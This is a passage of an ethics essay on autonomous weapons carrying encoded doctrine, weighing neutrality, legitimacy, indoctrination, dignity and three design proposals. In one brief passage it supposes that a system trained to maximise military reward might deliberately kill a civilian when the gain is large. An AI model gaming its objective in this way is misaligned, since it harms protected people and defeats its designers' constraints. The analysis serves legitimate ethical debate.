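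### Neutrality

Every target profile reflects values, because someone has to choose what to attack and how much harm to accept. A defender of encoded doctrine can conclude that an ideological weapon differs from an ordinary one only in degree, so nobody can object to it just for being ideological.

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) gives this argument its best support. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines for his Chicago factory. They made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then he had used them to replace the skilled workers who had organised a union, and the union was gone. The loyalty rule could similarly make a weapon less useful in battle but help a party stay in power.

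A machine can also have political effects that nobody planned. Winner describes a mechanical tomato harvester that suited only large farms because it cost more than $50,000. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner knew of nobody who claimed that the harvester's inventors had intended this.

Training methods may also favour some values over others. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, suggests that reinforcement learning suits moral theories that maximise a total, such as utilitarianism, better than theories based on rights. A system rewarded for military gains and penalised for civilian deaths might learn to kill a civilian deliberately when the gain is large enough. The law never allows this, but engineers may find it hard to guarantee that a system trained to maximise a score will never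 do it.

The premise that no targeting system is neutral is therefore sound, which is also a problem for the Pentagon's demand for models without "ideological tuning". Winner uses "politics" for any arrangement of power and authority, so every army is political in his sense. But encoded values are not all alike. Laws against murder and heresy both express values, but people of many faiths can support a law against murder, while a law against heresy enforces one faith on everyone.

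The main duties of IHL are like the law against murder in that people with different beliefs can each have their own reasons to accept them. China, Saudi Arabia and the Holy See agree on little about politics or religion, but all three have joined Additional Protocol I, which protects civilians. A rule based on one party's creed has no such support from the people it is used against.

This reply has limits, because some states have not joined the Protocol and most armed groups had no part in writing it. Lawyers also disagree about what parts of the law mean, so a programmer who had to decide whether the ban on adverse distinction covers attacks would be taking a side. These disputes make it unclear exactly which values are accepted, but "attack only military targets" is still more widely accepted than "attack this party's members".

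Winner's conclusion also counts against defenders of encoded doctrine. He compares design choices to legislation because they become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and he wants people to examine them as carefully as they examine laws. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) likewise notes a long-standing concern that technology can lock in values and relationships of authority, which gives designers some responsibility for them. If every weapon carries values, governments have more reason to justify the values they choose.

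### Legitimacy

Gabriel thinks developers should not look for the true morality and program it into machines. He follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about how to live. Even someone who had found the moral truth could not expect to convince everyone by evidence and reasoning alone. Gabriel warns that building a single doctrine into powerful technology could therefore lead to domination.

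His paper is about AI in general, but its reasoning can be extended to weapons:

1. A rule for using lethal force is legitimate only if the people subject to it could reasonably accept it.
2. Reasonable people disagree about religion and politics.
3. People who reject a doctrine can reasonably reject a rule that depends on it, even if the doctrine happens to be true.
4. A rule for using lethal force that depends on such a doctrine is therefore illegitimate.

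The obvious reply is that enemies never consent to each other's rules of engagement. If legitimacy required the enemy's consent, firing a missile at a radar would be as illegitimate as the allegiance rule, and only a pacifist could accept the argument.

That reply would defeat a requirement of actual consent, but the argument depends on what people could accept under fair conditions. Rawls proposed imagining that people choose rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Soldiers behind the veil could accept a rule that allows attacks on people in uniform, because it applies to both sides and protects anyone who surrenders.

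People who did not know which community they belonged to would have good reason to reject a rule that gives some deaths half the weight of others. When a weapon chooses between release points, such a rule can raise total expected deaths but cannot lower them, so these people would face the lowest risk if all deaths counted equally.

A critic can still object that this test doesn't apply between enemies. Rawls developed the veil of ignorance for members of one society, who share institutions and need to cooperate, unlike armies at war. The objection is plausible for soldiers, who may kill each other without any agreement about justice. It is much less plausible for civilians, because states already accept a duty to protect enemy civilians.

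The reply about enemies does not justify the loyalty rule, because the people subject to that rule include the government's own citizens. A citizen who did not know which party he would support could hardly agree that the country's weapons should obey only one of them. A party that claimed the voters' approval after winning an election would still control the weapons after losing the next one if its officers held the only valid credentials. Gabriel also denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to determine how AI is used there.

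A government might answer that such dangerous weapons need strict central control. Winner argues that the atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command under any regime. That argument would justify coded locks like those on nuclear weapons, but not a test of party loyalty.

The restraint rule does better behind the veil. Someone who might belong to any faith would have a reason to want worshippers spared. Someone who might have no religion could ask why the rule covers prayers but not a school concert, but extending it to other large gatherings would meet that objection. The word "never" is a bigger problem, because someone who might live in a town under fire from rocket launchers beside a mosque would want an exception for weapons that are firing.

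### Indoctrinated soldiers

Armies have long taught soldiers what to believe as well as how to shoot. One argument is that encoding the same doctrine in a weapon adds no new wrong if the weapon would kill the same people the soldiers would.

In *Hitler's Army*, the historian Omer Bartov studied the heavily indoctrinated German army that fought the Soviet Union in the Second World War. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he used letters and diaries to show that propaganda motivated soldiers both to fight well and to commit unprecedented crimes. The book's publisher, Oxford University Press, adds that soldiers justified their atrocities by seeing their victims as subhuman.

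Bartov attributes the crimes only partly to belief. A review on the history website Not Even Past describes his account of a "perversion of discipline", in which commanders could have a man executed for shirking but let soldiers terrorise local people with impunity. The evidence also calls for caution, because military censors could read soldiers' letters, and German troops had already committed atrocities in Poland in 1939, before the fighting that Bartov emphasises. But his account still gives indoctrination a large role in the crimes, so it is a poor justification for indoctrinating software in the same way.

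Machines would also make the method faster to spread and redirect. According to Not Even Past, Bartov describes Nazi indoctrination that began long before the war. A government with a working ideological weapon could copy its software to thousands more weapons as fast as factories could build them. It could also change the chosen enemy overnight, without persuading anyone to hate the new one.

Copies of the same software would behave more uniformly than soldiers who had heard the same speeches. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 50 soldiers independently has a 5% chance of refusing to carry out a massacre. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8%. If a weapon's software has a 5% chance of blocking the same order, and 50 weapons run identical copies in the same conditions, the chance that all 50 carry it out is 95%, because every copy would respond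 the same way.

Real soldiers do not act independently of one another, since they fear punishment and copy each other. Bartov found that the German army largely held together even as it faced destruction, with fewer mutinies than in the First World War. The chance of refusal can therefore be small in an army that combines propaganda with executions. But the threat of execution suggests that German commanders did not trust propaganda alone to secure obedience. Software needs no such threat, and using a weapon that carries out every order also means that no reluctant soldier is there as a witness.

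In principle, wrong values are easier to correct in machines than in people. Engineers could delete a written rule from every weapon they could reach, but nobody could do the same with the Nazi beliefs of millions of veterans after 1945. A leaning learned in training would be harder to remove than a written rule, and someone with authority would first have to want to remove it.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, treat the possibility of revision as an ethical requirement for autonomous robots. They argue that no robot can match human values perfectly, partly because values change and partly because nobody can choose them on behalf of everyone. The remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited and justified, and if people can still revise their assessment of it. They do not discuss weapons. An ideological weapon would meet their last condition only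 if people outside the ruling group could challenge the rule, and a secret programme would prevent that.

Comparing the weapon to an indoctrinated soldier has another problem. A government that can build an autonomous weapon can also build one without the doctrine. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* quotes the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin, who sees an advantage in machines that kill without illegitimate motives such as religious or racial discrimination. A government that encodes the weighting rule gives up that advantage by building the soldier's prejudice into the machine.

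### Dignity

Some critics object to killing by machine, whatever doctrine is built into it. Heller sets out their arguments in order to reject them. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, thought that letting a machine determine whether to use force may treat a person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer object that the victim becomes a "data point".

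The dignity argument against autonomous weapons assumes that a killing can respect human dignity only if the killer recognises the victim as a human being. A machine cannot do this, because it only compares sensor readings with a category. On this view, an autonomous weapon violates the dignity of everyone it kills, even if they are all lawful targets and the weapon never makes a mistake.

Heller replies that human soldiers seldom meet this standard either. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet does not know the people below, and neither do the drone crews who carry out signature strikes. Heller cites a drone pilot who said killing people was like squashing an ant. In a firefight, most soldiers are thinking about survival. Navies have also used a torpedo since the early 1960s that seeks out any submarine within range.

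He adds that the people who choose a weapon's target categories, not the weapon, make the decision to kill, and that they can understand the gravity of what they are doing. This view also answers an argument, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that duties in war require fighters who could trade places, and that machines cannot do so because they are not concerned with mortality as humans are. If the weapon is a tool, the duties hold between the commander who launches it and the people it attacks, all of whom are mortal.

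Heller's examples show that critics who object only to autonomous weapons are inconsistent, but they can avoid this by condemning signature strikes too. Heller admits that he cannot refute someone who thinks death by machine is dehumanising and that preventing it matters more than preventing mistaken deaths. Few people would hold that view however many people died as a result. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whom Heller cites, suggest that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh their own moral objection to these weapons.

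Heller's examples do not answer one version of the dignity argument, which objects to the category of people targeted rather than to the machine. A soldier is targeted for his role and can end the danger by surrendering, while someone targeted for a faith can escape only by abandoning or hiding it. The insult would be the same if a man with a rifle killed him. Heller's point that people choose the categories strengthens this objection, because it identifies those people as the source of the contempt.

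This version applies to the allegiance rule and, less directly, to the weighting rule, which counts some deaths as half a loss. It hardly applies to the loyalty rule, which sorts commanders rather than victims, and it does not apply to the restraint rule, which uses religion only to identify when people should be spared.

### Three proposals for what weapons may contain

The simplest proposal is to encode IHL and nothing else. Heller judges autonomous weapons by whether they follow IHL at least as well as soldiers do, and he believes they eventually will. But the proposal could treat IHL as only a minimum or also as a maximum. If IHL is only a minimum, a government may add the restraint rule, and may also add the loyalty rule as long as other officers can still stop an unlawful attack. If IHL is also a maximum, engineers must leave both rules out.

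The stricter reading would prevent most ideological additions, but it would also exclude mercy that the law does not require, so planners would have to protect worshippers with a no-strike list. The reading also would not settle who may command the weapon, so a party could still control it by choosing who received credentials.

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a smaller set of prohibitions, which they call "minimally-just AI". A person would choose the target as usual, but the weapon would abort if it unexpectedly detected a Red Cross symbol, another protected site or a signal of surrender. They consider this approach less likely to introduce fatal errors than Arkin's ethical governor, which reasons about everything that is permissible. A short list of prohibitions would also be easier for an outsider to check.

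Galliott and Scholz suggest programming in the locations of protected religious sites, which is close to the restraint rule. But their weapon would respond only to protected objects that planners had not expected. If planners knowingly approved a strike beside a mosque during prayers because the enemy had put a launcher there, the weapon would carry it out, whereas the restraint rule would stop it. Limiting the weapon's response to unexpected objects lets the army attack the launcher. An enemy also gains less by painting a false Red Cross on a building, since planners can examine the site beforehand.

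They also want weapons to reject unauthorised users, and give the example of a handgun stolen from a police officer. A ruling party could use this feature to enforce the loyalty rule by authorising only its own supporters. It could also add "never fire on party headquarters" to the list of prohibitions. Allowing only rules that block attacks therefore does not keep doctrine out.

Prohibitions can have side effects too. An operator who expects the weapon to catch mistakes may check targets less carefully. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) lists complacency and the transfer of responsibility among the possible consequences of its proposal. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt later went beyond prohibitions in *Taming the Killer Robot*, which proposes 11 positive principles for designers to embed in military AI.

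Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found wide support for principles such as fairness and responsibility but substantial disagreement about what they meant. This is a reason for caution about lists of principles, since two armies could both promise fairness and program opposite rules.

Value-sensitive design is a method for choosing values and has no fixed list of them. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Umbrello (2019) describes three kinds of investigation, in which designers identify the people affected and what they value, study how the technology works in practice, and test whether its technical features support those values. He would start with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which he considers more than sufficient to govern battlefield conduct.

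The method could greatly improve the restraint rule. Worshippers could tell designers about irregular ceremonies, the routes people take home and the small sects that a standard timetable omits. But Umbrello describes the people to consult as primarily military, and officers may know none of this. To protect worshippers, designers would have to consult people who might one day live near a target, including some in other countries.

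The result for the loyalty rule could depend on who is consulted. If the party had already appointed the senior officers, they could say that the army values loyalty to the party. Umbrello also wants designers to consider the values of the international community, which would count against the rule. However, he treats rules of engagement as governed internationally, whereas governments write their own and can include a doctrine in them.

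Van Lier and colleagues also doubt this kind of design method because it relies on evidence available during development, when designers may not know where a machine will operate or what it will learn. Umbrello strongly emphasizes context in his later book, *Designed for Death*, so designers who follow him would need to repeat the consultation when a weapon moved to a new region.

| Proposal | Restraint rule | Loyalty rule |
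|---|---|---|
| IHL as a minimum | Allowed if it treats all faiths alike | Allowed if other officers can stop an unlawful attack |
| IHL and nothing else | Left out of the software | Political test left out, but someone still issues the credentials |
| Minimal prohibitions | Partly included, since planned strikes near worshippers could go ahead | Possible, because the government decides who is authorised |
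| Value-sensitive design | Could improve if worshippers take part | Could be adopted if the ruling party's officers choose the values |

A government could combine the proposals by treating IHL as a minimum, adding only rules that block attacks, and consulting the people at risk. The restraint rule could pass all three tests if it covered other large gatherings and made an exception for launchers that were firing. Even then, a government could use its promise to spare worshippers to win support for a war it should not fight. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is a similar one, that fewer casualties make it easier for democracies to go to war.

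The loyalty rule would fail the consultation if opposition supporters took part, because they would be asked to accept weapons that a government they elected might be unable to command. Engineers could meet that objection by tying credentials to public offices and transferring them when the office-holders change. The weapon would still be as secure against thieves and rebels, but the party would lose its special protection.
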